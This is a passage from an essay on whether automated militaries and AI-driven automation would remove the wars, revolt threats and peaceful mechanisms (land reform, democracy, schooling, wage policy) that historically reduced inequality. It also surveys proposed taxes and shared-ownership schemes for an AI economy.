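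Operators would also be further from the crowd. A retired Bangladeshi brigadier told Reuters that unease had spread among the soldiers because "the troops are out and they are seeing what is happening". Protesters cannot talk with someone who watches them on a screen in another city, or appeal to him.

Machines might ease a dilemma that rulers face when they rely on human forces. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that troops are more likely to defect from rulers who have taken many measures to protect themselves against a coup. A ruler with automated forces would have less to fear from resentful officers but would have to trust whoever wrote the software, so Forethought's worry about hidden loyalties applies to dictators as well as to their victims.

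Forethought's proposal that AI systems follow the law would, in effect, make them refuse illegal orders. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards, though it expects some to be harder to remove than others. The law can also permit violence against civilians. Under the curfews in Bangladesh, security forces had official permission to shoot people on sight. The generals decided against it, but a machine built only to follow the law might have fired.

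### Cheap weapons and the evidence on fear

Rebels can also buy drones. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on automation and democracy, cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available outside governments within two decades. If so, rulers would still have a reason to appease the public, although the weapons would also reach people who represent nobody. If they do not spread that widely, von Knebel expects better weapons and surveillance to make governments less afraid of revolt. The war in Ukraine suggests this second outcome is more likely, since both armies use up drones in numbers that few rebel groups could replace.

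He also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy. He finds little connection between how many guns citizens own and whether they live in a democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO aircraft to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

Gun ownership is a poor test of that fear, however, because the crowds in Petrograd and Dhaka won when soldiers stopped obeying orders, without outgunning them. Von Knebel also focuses on transitions led by rulers and leaves out revolutions, which makes fear harder to detect. The studies of the Swing riots and of revolutions abroad did find that threats helped extend the vote.

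Von Knebel gives more weight to rulers' need for large armies and educated workers than to their fear of revolt, and machines could end that need too. He considers the automation of work, and the inequality it could bring, a greater danger to democracy than automated armies or cheaper repression. He acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases. If he is right about the past, ending rulers' fear of revolt would have less effect than Smith expects, and ending their need for workers would have more.

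### The power to destroy

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accept that a robotic military could make revolts much easier to suppress, but they do not think ordinary people would necessarily lose all their power along with their jobs. They write that power may come from "being necessary for production" or from "being sufficient for destruction", and that AI could spread the second kind while removing the first. Their example is a worker who demands a yearly income from the rich by threatening to release a virus. They call the legal ban on such threats a political question rather than a technological one. They hope for a system that gives people enough power to demand a say in laws and incomes but not enough to wreck the world, and they leave its design open.

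In the revolt example, destruction hurts the poor because they inherit whatever is left. A threat to destroy helps them only if the rich believe it and would lose more than the poor if it were carried out.

Suppose saboteurs could destroy a tenth of the income of the rich each year, or 6% of national income. The rich would gain by paying anything less than 6% to prevent it. But the saboteurs would get nothing from carrying out the threat once the rich refused, and the rich might prefer to spend the money on surveillance. The payments would also go to whoever could make a frightening threat, possibly a handful of people with no wider support. By contrast, a garrison's refusal to shoot worked only if thousands of soldiers joined in, and nobody had to die.

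## The record of peaceful mechanisms

If machines ended both a government's need for soldiers and its fear of revolt, inequality could still fall through land reform, elections, schooling or taxes. Premise 4 holds that these peaceful mechanisms are too weak to reduce inequality on their own. Whether it is right depends on how far each of them has reduced inequality, how long the fall lasted, and whether war or the threat of revolt contributed to it.

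In an extract from his book in The Economist, Scheidel writes that the violent compressions of inequality "invariably dwarfed" any that came about by entirely peaceful means. The word "entirely" makes the claim easier to defend, since almost every twentieth-century government had some reason to fear a war or a revolution, and few compressions could therefore count as entirely peaceful. A background threat should count against a peaceful mechanism only if there is some sign that it moved the government to act.

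### Land reform

Land reform takes farmland from large owners and sells or gives it to the people who work it. It has affected well over a billion people since the Second World War, according to the political scientist Michael Albertus. The strongest cases are Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Japanese tenants commonly paid 50–60% of their crop in rent, and the top 3% of landowners held 29% of the land. Between 1947 and 1949 the government, under American occupation, let landlords keep a limited area, took the rest and sold it cheaply to the tenants already farming it. The share of farmland owned by the people farming it rose from 51% to 89% in Japan and from 59% to 90% in Taiwan (Chiang, Fan and Hsu 2025, *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*). In South Korea, tenants had worked more than 70% of the land, and the reform of 1950 virtually ended tenancy, according to Kim and Lee (2025).

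Taiwan's land reform shows how much a tenant could gain. On a farm that grew 100 sacks of rice a year, the average rent in 1948 was about 57 sacks. A 1949 law capped rent at 37.5. From 1951 the state sold public land for two and a half times the yearly crop, payable over ten years, so a buyer owed 25 sacks a year before any interest, and nothing once the land was paid off. A 1953 law broke up the larger private estates. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, calculate that the reforms moved 24% of the island's arable land. They doubt the common belief that this launched Taiwan's economic boom, since the sale of public land explains at most a sixth of the rise in rice yields and the breakup of estates did not raise them. But redistribution can reduce inequality without raising output. The usual estimates put Taiwan's income Gini at about 0.56 in 1953 and 0.32 in 1964,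 although the 1953 survey covered only some 300 families.

War helped bring about all three reforms. Japan had just been defeated. Taiwan's ruling Nationalists had lost the Chinese mainland to Communists who promised land to peasants, and in 1947 the Nationalists had killed thousands of Taiwanese while crushing an uprising. Their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, urged senior party members to learn from the Communists' methods. The Nationalists were also newcomers who owed nothing to the local landlords. Third Bit's *Land to the Landless* (2026) argues that outsiders imposed all three reforms, which put the reforms beyond the landlords' usual influence.

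But fear of communism does not fully explain how far land reforms went. Kim's *Security trumps ideology* attributes the difference between the American occupiers' sweeping reform in Japan and their very limited one in southern Korea to security, since Japan was safer. South Vietnam was fighting a communist insurgency when it passed its land reform in 1970, yet Chiang and colleagues class that reform, like those of India and the Philippines, as only partly implemented. In all three countries, landlords had close ties to the politicians in charge. Elsewhere, according to World Politics Review's *Cultivating Equality*, owners of large estates where tenants worked mostly on the landlord's own farm usually responded to the threat of reform by evicting the tenants or turning them into wage labourers.

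The Indian state of Kerala is the best example of land reform by an elected government. The Communist Party won the 1957 state election on a platform that included land reform. The central government dismissed the party from office before it could finish the reform, but the party returned to power and passed the Kerala Land Reforms Act in 1969, which abolished tenancy. The reform helped tenants far more than landless labourers, many of whom received only a house plot. By the early 2010s, surveys of household spending ranked Kerala among the most unequal states in India, so the reform did not keep the state equal after its economy moved away from farming.

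In Latin America, most land redistribution took place under dictators. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites Albertus's estimate that governments there expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008. An early draft by Albertus, *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, gives roughly 140 million for 1951–90 alone, so the totals are approximate. Albertus argues that landowners in a democracy can stop a reform at many points, since the legislature can refuse to fund it or officials can fail to carry it out. A dictator who doesn't depend on landowners can break their power and win over the peasants at the same time. *Political regimes and redistribution* (Albertus, 2011) found that dictators who expropriated land tended to stay in office longer.

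These reforms needed no war, but many depended on a ruler's wish to reduce pressure from below. Peru's officers, for example, had fought rural guerrillas in 1965, and in 1969 their military government began one of the region's largest land reforms. A dictator with automated forces would have less reason to seek peasants' support. Land reform can also do little to reduce inequality in a rich country now, because farmland is a small part of what its richest people own.

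### Democracy

In the standard theory, which the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard set out in 1981, democracy should lower inequality because the voter in the middle usually earns less than the average. Suppose three people earn 2, 3 and 7, and vote on a flat tax that the government divides equally among them. The average is 4, so each percentage point of tax costs the middle voter 0.03 and returns 0.04, less the cost of running the system. The middle voter will therefore support some tax.

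But a more unequal country won't necessarily vote for more redistribution. If the three people earn 0, 4 and 8, the average is still 4 and the Gini is higher, at 0.44 instead of 0.28. The middle voter now gets back exactly what they pay in, and will vote against the tax if it has any cost. The example comes from *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013), which tested the theory on 184 countries between 1960 and 2010 by comparing countries that became democratic with others over the same years.

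Tax revenue rose by about 16% in the long run after a country became democratic, which would take a government that had collected 20% of GDP to about 23%. More children also went to secondary school, but inequality did not fall in any consistent way. This result counts against an earlier claim by Acemoglu and Robinson, who co-wrote the paper and had argued in 2000 that democracy reduced inequality.

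Part of the reason may be poor data on inequality. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that inequality tended to rise after democratisation where a few people owned most of the land, which suggests that landowners kept control of policy by other means. It also tended to rise where the middle class was relatively rich, perhaps because the middle class used its votes to tax both the rich and the poor for its own benefit. When apartheid ended in South Africa, some Black citizens entered well-paid jobs that the law had closed to all of them, which probably widened income gaps among Black South Africans. Wider gaps of this kind raise the Gini coefficient, even though opening those jobs made the country fairer.

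The study starts in 1960, so it does not cover the first extensions of the vote in Europe. Its finding fits the earlier evidence that universal male suffrage did not raise top tax rates without a mass war.

### Schooling

Schooling can reduce inequality by making educated workers less scarce, but it may raise inequality at first. Suppose unschooled workers earn 10 and schooled workers earn 20. If a tenth of workers have schooling, the Gini for pay is 0.08. If four-tenths do, it rises to 0.17, because more people have moved ahead of the rest. It then falls only if schooling spreads to most of the workforce or the pay advantage shrinks. If four-tenths have schooling but schooled workers earn only 15, the Gini is 0.10.

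In South Korea, schooling expanded rapidly and the pay advantage of educated workers shrank. The economists Dae-Il Kim and Robert Topel found that wage inequality there fell between the early 1970s and the late 1980s as the supply of educated workers grew. Pay gaps began to widen again in the 1990s. No war caused the fall, but it took place amid political unrest. In 1980 Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had taken power, crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju. He needed public support, and his government then greatly increased university places. In the United States, schooling helped to narrow pay gaps in the 1940s, but so did wartime demand for unskilled workers.

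Schooling works through wages, so it does little about income from property.

### Economic crises

A financial crash hurts shareholders first, so it can look like a compression. The income share of the richest 1% of Americans fell by about five percentage points between 2007 and 2009, but had recovered most of the loss by 2012. Anthony Atkinson and Salvatore Morelli studied crises in 25 countries over the century to 2010 and found no regular pattern in how inequality changed afterwards.

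The Great Depression is the most important possible exception, if Vincent Geloso and co-authors are right that American inequality fell more in the 1930s than during the war. But that decade also brought the Wagner Act, higher income taxes and Social Security, so the crash may have mattered mainly because it changed what voters would accept. Piketty likewise describes the crisis as discrediting economic liberalism and justifying new kinds of state intervention. He adds that the 2008 crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic weakened beliefs about how much public debt is acceptable. Neither has yet led to taxes on the scale of the 1930s.

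### Latin America after 2000

Latin America is the best test of peaceful levelling, because inequality fell in much of the region while it was rising or stable almost everywhere else. No large war or revolution came before the fall. Giovanni Andrea Cornia calculated from household surveys that the average Gini fell by 0.055 between 2002 and 2010. It had risen for two decades before that, so part of the fall reversed the earlier rise.

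Narrowing pay gaps were the main cause of the fall in inequality in Latin America. More workers had finished school, and employers paid a smaller premium for education and experience. Pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers. In Brazil, the minimum wage more than doubled after inflation between 1996 and 2018, and the economists Niklas Engbom and Christian Moser attribute 45% of the fall in earnings inequality to that increase. A global boom in commodity prices between about 2003 and 2013 also helped by raising the region's export income, which increased demand.

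Cash transfers to poor families came second. Programmes such as Brazil's Bolsa Família are cheap and reach the people who need them, but they are small compared with the total wage bill. De Rosa, Flores and Morgan (2022), in *More Unequal or Not as Rich?*, found that taxes and cash transfers visibly changed the trend only in Brazil around 2004–05 and Uruguay in 2007. Sales taxes and other taxes on goods raise more than half of the region's tax revenue, and they took back much of what transfers gave the poor.

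#### Why tax data show a smaller fall

Surveys miss most of what the very rich earn, either because rich people don't answer or because they leave out income from property. The village of ten households shows how this can create a false trend. Nine households earn $10,000 each. The tenth earns $30,000 in salary and $60,000 in profit, but reports only the salary. Ten years later the nine earn $15,000 each, and the tenth earns the same salary and $105,000 in profit. Every household's income has grown by half, so the true Gini is still 0.40, but the survey's Gini has dropped from 0.15 to 0.08.

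De Rosa and colleagues corrected the surveys of ten countries in three steps.

1. They used tax and social security records to give more weight to people with high incomes, whom the surveys undercount.
2. They scaled up each type of income to match the national accounts. Property income needed the largest correction, usually by a factor of five to ten.
3. They assigned profits that companies had kept to the people who probably owned those companies.

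Correcting the surveys roughly doubled estimated total income in most countries and raised the Gini by about 0.10. After the corrections, the fall in pre-tax inequality disappeared in Brazil, Chile and Mexico, and inequality rose in Costa Rica, where the surveys had shown no change. Inequality still fell in Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador and Uruguay, but by less. Peru is a borderline case.

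The result depends on how much one trusts the national accounts, which are also unreliable in the region. De Rosa and colleagues write that Latin America is either more unequal than surveys suggest or poorer than official statistics indicate. Brazil's result depends less on the national accounts, because tax records alone flattened its inequality trend before any scaling to those accounts. The third step is the most open to challenge, because few people report dividends in surveys and the researchers had to guess who owned the companies from dividends and employers' incomes.

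Ordinary workers' gains remain after the corrections. Pay gaps still narrowed in most countries, and inequality among the bottom 99% fell in nearly every country, though not in Costa Rica. During the commodity boom, the incomes of the richest 1% grew faster than average only in Chile, Mexico and El Salvador. In most countries, the next 9%, who are well paid but seldom own large companies, lost ground.

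If health care and schooling count as income for the families that use them, inequality fell in every country studied except Mexico, where spending on both had stagnated. This is a generous way to count, because poor families can't pay rent with them. But it does include services that richer families would otherwise have to buy.

#### Where the region stands now

The fall in inequality ended around 2015, shortly after the commodity boom, and reversed in several countries. After that, inequality rose faster in the corrected figures than in the surveys.

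Surveys have since recorded new falls in inequality in the two largest countries, Brazil and Mexico. Brazil's official Gini for household income per person was 0.506 in 2024, the lowest since the current series began in 2012. Mexico's official Gini for household income fell from 0.449 in 2016 to 0.391 in 2024, as the government more than doubled the minimum wage after inflation and expanded pensions and other transfers. Mexico's surveys overstated the earlier fall, so they may overstate this one too. According to the World Inequality Database (2024), the richest 1% of Mexicans receive 27% of national income. In Brazil, Sérgio Gobetti and colleagues estimated from tax returns that the top 1%'s share of income rose from about 20% in 2017 to about 24% in 2023. The poor and the very rich may both have gained relative to the people between them.

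Bolivia had one of the largest falls in inequality, with its Gini dropping from around 0.6 in 2000 to 0.42 in 2019 in World Bank survey figures. De Rosa and colleagues could not include it for lack of suitable data, so nobody knows how much of the fall would remain after correcting the survey figures. The fall was not peaceful either. In October 2003 the army killed dozens of people protesting against plans to export gas, and the uprising drove out the president. More protests forced out his successor in 2005. Bolivians then elected Evo Morales, who took a larger share of gas revenue for the state and spent part of it on pensions and payments to families with schoolchildren.

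### China since 2008

China's official income Gini peaked at 0.491 in 2008, fell to 0.462 in 2015, and has stayed close to 0.465 since then. The fall reversed only about a sixth of the increase from around 0.30, the level when the market reforms began.

As China's surplus of farm workers ran down, factories had to pay migrants more. The government also abolished the farm tax in 2006, raised minimum wages, and extended health insurance and basic pensions to the countryside. Officials may have acted partly from fear, since the police had counted 87,000 public disturbances in 2005, many of them over land seizures and unpaid wages. Nothing suggests they thought a revolution was near, though, and factories would have had to raise wages anyway.

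The Chinese surveys share the weakness of the Latin American ones. Piketty, Yang and Zucman, who also used tax data, found that the share of the richest 10% stopped rising in the mid-2000s but did not fall much afterwards. China therefore shows that a peaceful mechanism can halt a steep rise in inequality, but gives much weaker evidence that one can reverse it.

### American pay after 2020

After 2020, pay in the United States rose faster for low-paid workers than for higher-paid ones, for the first time in decades outside a few short booms. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), the economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated that this reversed nearly 40% of the increase since 1980 in the gap between workers at the 90th percentile of pay and those at the 10th.

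The proposed explanation is competition between employers. When businesses reopened, many could not find staff, and young workers without degrees moved to better-paid jobs. Employers who had been able to pay little because their workers rarely left now had to match other employers' offers, and pay rose most where workers were scarcest.

The narrowing followed an epidemic, one of Scheidel's four shocks, but it came about very differently from the narrowing after the Black Death. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, most of them past working age, which was far too few deaths to make labour scarce for long. Early retirement, lower immigration and about $5 trillion of federal relief did more to make labour scarce. A government could repeat the spending without a pandemic, although it might also repeat the inflation that came with it.

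The improvement was large but brief. By 2025, pay was growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter, so the gap had begun to widen again. No new law protected the gains the way the Wagner Act had protected those of the 1940s. The narrowing was also only in wages, while the rise in share prices after 2020 went mostly to people who were already rich.

### How the falls compare

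| Case | How far inequality fell | How long it lasted | War or threat of revolt behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries, 1914–50 | Average income Gini from above 0.5 to below 0.3 | Three decades or more | Yes, two world wars |
| Land reform in Japan | Owner-farmed land from 51% to 89% | Decades | Yes, defeat and occupation |
| Land reform in South Korea | Tenancy from over 70% of farmland to almost none | Decades | Yes, a divided country and then war |
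| Land reform in Taiwan | Owner-farmed land from 59% to 90% | Decades | Yes, defeat in a civil war |
| Land reform in Kerala | Tenancy abolished, effect on incomes unclear | Spending very unequal by the 2010s | No |
| New democracies since 1960 | No consistent fall | None to measure | Varied |
| Schooling in South Korea | Pay gaps narrowed | About two decades | Not directly |
| American crash of 2007–09 | Top 1% share down about 5 points | About three years | No |
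| Latin America, 2002–10 | Average Gini down 0.055 in surveys, less with tax data | Until about 2015 | Mostly no |
| Bolivia, 2000–19 | Gini from about 0.6 to 0.42 in surveys | At least two decades | Yes, the uprising of 2003 |
| China, 2008–15 | Gini from 0.491 to 0.462 | Still near the lower level | Fear of unrest possible |
| American pay after 2020 | Nearly 40% of the rise since 1980 undone | A few years | No, but it followed a pandemic |

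The rows measure more than one kind of inequality. Land ownership can become much more equal while incomes change less, and measures of wage inequality leave out profits.

Latin America's Gini, as measured by surveys, fell by about 0.007 a year between 2002 and 2010. In the industrial countries it fell by roughly 0.2 between 1914 and 1950, or a little under 0.006 a year. Peaceful mechanisms reduced the Gini about as fast as the era of the world wars did, but they stopped working much sooner, and the region's fall is smaller in the corrected figures. Matching the wartime fall peacefully would take a commodity boom, or something like it, lasting about thirty years.

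Peaceful mechanisms have been good at raising incomes at the bottom of the distribution, but they have been far less effective than war at reducing the share of the very top. The richest 1% of Japanese lost two-thirds of their income share between 1938 and 1945. In Brazil, the incomes of the richest 1% kept pace with the average throughout a decade of falling pay gaps. No peaceful mechanism in the table made a large and lasting reduction in the largest fortunes.

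Wealth continued to become more equal in peacetime from 1950 to 1980 as home ownership spread, notably in Sweden. The largest peaceful fall in inequality may have occurred in those decades. But the period's tax rates, unions and welfare systems had grown during the wars, so both Scheidel and his critics can cite it as evidence.

### Keeping inequality low

Scheidel's point that keeping inequality low is easier than lowering it may explain some of this pattern. A government that already has high taxes and strong unions needs only to defend them, and the people who benefit will help. Land reform also turned people who might once have joined a revolution into defenders of the new distribution. Chiang and colleagues found that Japanese districts where more households had received land voted more for conservative parties in 1955 and less for the Socialists, although a Socialist had led the government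 for part of the reform. They think the new owners wanted stability above all, and their sons tended to vote the same way.

Keeping inequality low is not easy either. Scheidel told The Economist that American transfer programmes, from the New Deal to the Great Society, had reduced income inequality, but that the gains had since disappeared. He expects globalisation and ageing populations to strain European welfare states and doubts that they will keep inequality from rising.

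Branko Milanovic, in *Global Inequality* (2016), gives peaceful mechanisms more credit. He sorts the causes of falling inequality into "malign" forces (war, civil conflict, epidemics and state collapse) and "benign" ones. The benign forces include wider schooling, pressure from unions and left-wing parties, pensions and health care for an ageing population, and technology that raises demand for low-skilled workers. He argues that only malign forces could reduce inequality before industrialization, when average incomes hardly grew, and that both kinds could once economies began to grow steadily. He expects inequality to rise and fall in long waves, and does not believe that growth automatically reduces it. Scheidel agrees on this last point. In his introduction, quoted by Niepelt in *Stability vs. Equality?*, he finds no compelling evidence that economic development as such narrows inequality.

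Latin America's experience supports Milanovic's argument, since three of his benign forces were at work there and pay gaps narrowed without a war. But those forces hardly affected income from property. Benign and violent forces are harder to separate in the rich countries, as Scheidel accepted when he told the New Statesman (2017) that democracy, unions and universal education had "interacted with these violent shocks".

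Like Piketty, Milanovic thinks inequality helped cause the First World War. In his view, very unequal countries had too little demand at home, so their investors looked for profits abroad, which led to rivalry for colonies.

Piketty lists strikes, the American civil rights movement and the long campaign against apartheid among the things that moved societies towards equality. Some people died in these conflicts, so they were less gentle than the word "benign" suggests, but they also fit poorly among Scheidel's four shocks. The same is true of Bolivia's uprising, which killed far fewer people than a war and brought to power a government that kept spending on the poor for more than a decade.

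## Redistribution without war in an AI economy

Most of the recent peaceful falls in inequality came from changes in pay. If AI does most of the work, wages will be a smaller part of income, and equality will depend more on who owns the machines and whether governments can tax them.

### Why more capital has meant higher wages

In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel explain why the rich have not captured everyone else's income as their wealth has grown. Capital has needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each extra piece of equipment earns its owner less than the last. Workers, however, become more valuable when they have more equipment to use. When the rich save, wages therefore rise and the return on capital falls.

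The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily businesses switch between capital and labour when their relative price changes. If capital per worker doubles, the ratio of capital income to wages is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/σ). Suppose owners of capital start with 40% of national income.

| σ | How easily machines replace workers | Capital's share after capital per worker doubles | After it grows eightfold |
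|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | With difficulty | 25% | 8% |
| 1 | Fairly easily | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | Very easily | 49% | 65% |
| Infinite | Perfectly | 57% | 84% |

Saving by the rich shrinks their share of income if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, and enlarges it if the elasticity is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not an easy substitute for labour in the American economy. Even so, capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries, because new technology kept raising the amount of equipment each worker could use.

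Piketty assumed that capital had always substituted easily for labour, which is partly why he expected fortunes to keep growing until a war or other shock. If Trammell and Patel are right, he was wrong about the past, and Scheidel's claim that stability favours the rich would have to rest on other causes, such as their political influence.

### Ownership after full automation

The correction ends once machines can do every job. Additional robots no longer need additional workers, so they stay useful as their number grows, and nearly all income goes to the robots' owners.

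In the United States, the wealthiest 1% hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorer half holds 1%. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

If all income came from capital and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure, because shares would gain more from automation than houses would, and they use 0.95 as an illustration. The highest income Gini they report for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

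The village of ten households shows how the labour share affects the Gini. Suppose all ten earn the same wages and one of them also owns all the capital. The village's total income is $180,000.

| Labour share | Each of the nine | Richest household | Gini | Total income needed to keep the nine at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | $10,000 | $90,000 | 0.40 | $180,000 |
| 40% | $7,200 | $115,200 | 0.54 | $250,000 |
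| 20% | $3,600 | $147,600 | 0.72 | $500,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $180,000 | 0.90 | No amount is enough |

Economic growth can protect the nine from becoming poorer while the labour share falls, but it does nothing for the Gini.

Trammell and Patel also think that individual fortunes may break up less often. Today some heirs waste their money, and the founders of new companies overtake old families. AI could help the rich set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending the capital. If machines started the new companies, existing owners would collect the gains. A family that did spend its fortune could never earn it back by working. Automated warfare would already have made the large shocks on Scheidel's list less likely, so little would disperse wealth unless governments did it deliberately.

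### Could owners really take everything?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way but doubts that it can reach 100%. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to keep paying enough to attract savers however much of it already existed. If savers want a return of 3% a year, and rapid progress makes a chip lose 30% of its value in a year, the return on new equipment would have to stay at 33% a year. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that, and capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

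In the village, those shares give a Gini of 0.63 to 0.72, so Albrecht's version of the future would still be extremely unequal, though people would earn some wages.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds the assumptions implausible. They suppose that people, rather than AI systems, will go on owning the capital and controlling governments, and that the law will protect private property on any scale. He is also less troubled by inequality itself, since a tiny tax could make everyone rich if the economy were thousands of times larger. But he worries that wealth turns into power. He doubts that voters would still hold real power once they were no longer a source of economic or military strength, and without that power, even the tiny tax would depend on the owners' generosity.

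### Wages so far

American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy in Nearly a Century* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) attributes the figure to the Commerce Department and reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which the share is below half. The economy grew quickly that quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

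The official labour share, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It differs from the other figure because it covers only nonfarm businesses and counts part of self-employed income as pay. Output per hour in these businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, while pay per hour rose only 1.0% after inflation.

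Revisions can change these numbers by a few tenths of a point. In September, *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reported a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter. The Bureau must have since raised the 52.8% figure, because it now calls 53.0% the lowest on record. The long decline is much larger than any such revision, as Crosby puts the share at 63.9% at the start of 2000.

Much of the decline in the labour share came before modern AI. The news site GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad and, more recently, to automation and possibly AI. The figures also count the cost of replacing worn-out equipment as part of capital's share, so data centres full of short-lived chips could lower the labour share without making owners richer. Corporate profits, however, are also at a record share of income. The evidence fits Trammell and Patel's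 forecast, but it would also fit a world in which AI remained a tool. In that case, they write, human work could become the bottleneck and the labour share might rise.

### The mechanisms that would weaken

More schooling will not reduce inequality if employers no longer need the skills it teaches. Minimum wages and collective bargaining can still narrow pay gaps, but if labour's share of income were 20%, they could not redistribute the other 80%. Strikes would also be less effective against an employer whose machines could keep working.

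Home ownership did much to equalize wealth after 1950, when housing was a large part of ordinary people's wealth. Housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. But an ordinary house does not help build robots or run computers, and much of its value may come from being close to other people's jobs. Trammell and Patel doubt that owners of cheap houses would share in a boom driven by automation, even if the very rich bid up the price of the best beaches.

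Poor countries would also lose a peaceful way to catch up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich countries, largely by importing equipment that made their workers more productive. If the equipment needs no workers, a country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it already has. Some countries with valuable natural resources could still catch up, but such resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

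Democracies might redistribute more easily in an AI economy, as long as they remain democracies. Governments now avoid very high taxes partly because they want people to work hard and start businesses, but robots work without such incentives. Trammell and Patel add that people regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so voters might tax it more willingly.

### What governments could tax

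The tax system would have to change first, because it relies on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% when capital's share is 40%, 26% when it is 70%, and under 10% when it is 90%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of GDP. To collect that from wages alone when capital's share was 70%, the government would need a tax rate of 83%.

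Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving first to taxes on consumption. Such a tax takes the same share of spending every year, so it gives people no reason to save less. It also reaches existing fortunes when their owners spend them. Consumption taxes usually fall heavily on the poor, but poorer households can gain if the government returns the money in equal payments. In the village, a 20% tax on spending would raise $36,000 if every household spent its whole income, and each household would get back $3,600. The nine poorer households would each pay $2,000 and gain a net $1,600, while the richest would lose a net $14,400.

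The rich save much of their income, though, so a consumption tax would barely reduce their ownership of the machines. If AI systems came to use most resources for their own purposes, the tax would also leave most of the economy untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the capital of those systems directly, at around 4% a year in a simple version of their model.

They also favour heavy taxes on economic rents, which are returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. Land, radio frequencies, unique datasets and monopolies can all produce them. A tax on rents does not discourage investment, but officials have trouble telling a rent from a reward for taking risks.

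Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital itself at progressive rates, so that ownership spreads as well as income. They would also tax large inheritances heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had meant to spend before they died, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than a yearly tax on the living.

Albrecht objects that taxes on capital would hurt workers during the transition. In his model, savers stop investing if their after-tax return falls below a fixed level. If capital earns 40% of income, σ is 1 and capital does not wear out, a 20% tax on capital income would eventually shrink the capital stock by about 31% and wages by 14%. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would end up 2% worse off. The assumption about savers is strong, since many people would probably accept a lower return. The objection also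 weakens as wages disappear, because somebody with no wage gains from any payment. A tax on capital could therefore become a good way to help workers late in automation, even if it is a bad one early on.

### Sharing the ownership

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals in a single model, in which the government pays out the revenue from each tax equally. In this model, once AI can do all essential work, the scarce input is hardware such as computers and robots, and its owners receive nearly all income.

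| Policy | Effect on who owns capital | Lasting effect on income inequality after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing power | None | Lower |
| Permits to build computers and robots | None | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy | None | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | None | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on the use of AI software | None | None |

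Universal basic capital gives every citizen a share in the income of companies. A tax on AI software, such as a charge for each token (a small unit of text that AI models process), could work for a while, but it would become less effective as software becomes abundant and earns a shrinking share of income. These predictions concern only the direction of change, and they assume that people stay in control of the AI.

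Growiec and colleagues rank taxes on capital above taxes on consumption, while Korinek and Lockwood would start by taxing consumption. They differ mostly because Growiec and colleagues ask which policies reduce inequality, whereas Korinek and Lockwood also consider how much investment a tax discourages.

Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their basic capital, or ownership will soon become concentrated again. Russia tried something close to basic capital in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply.

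Funds that keep the shares in common have lasted longer. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and Norway's oil fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025. Neither fund required a war, but both governments already had the right to the oil revenue, so they did not have to take anything from private owners. A government that wanted a similar stake in AI would have to buy it, tax companies for it, or obtain it before the companies became very valuable. Korinek and Lockwood suggest starting such funds now, partly because a public stake would insure people against uncertainty about how far automation will go.

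### Capital that can leave

Most rich countries already tax capital less than wages, partly because investors can move capital abroad. Full automation could make moving it easier by raising returns. Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new profits into the other country, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after a little over eight years. At a return of 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

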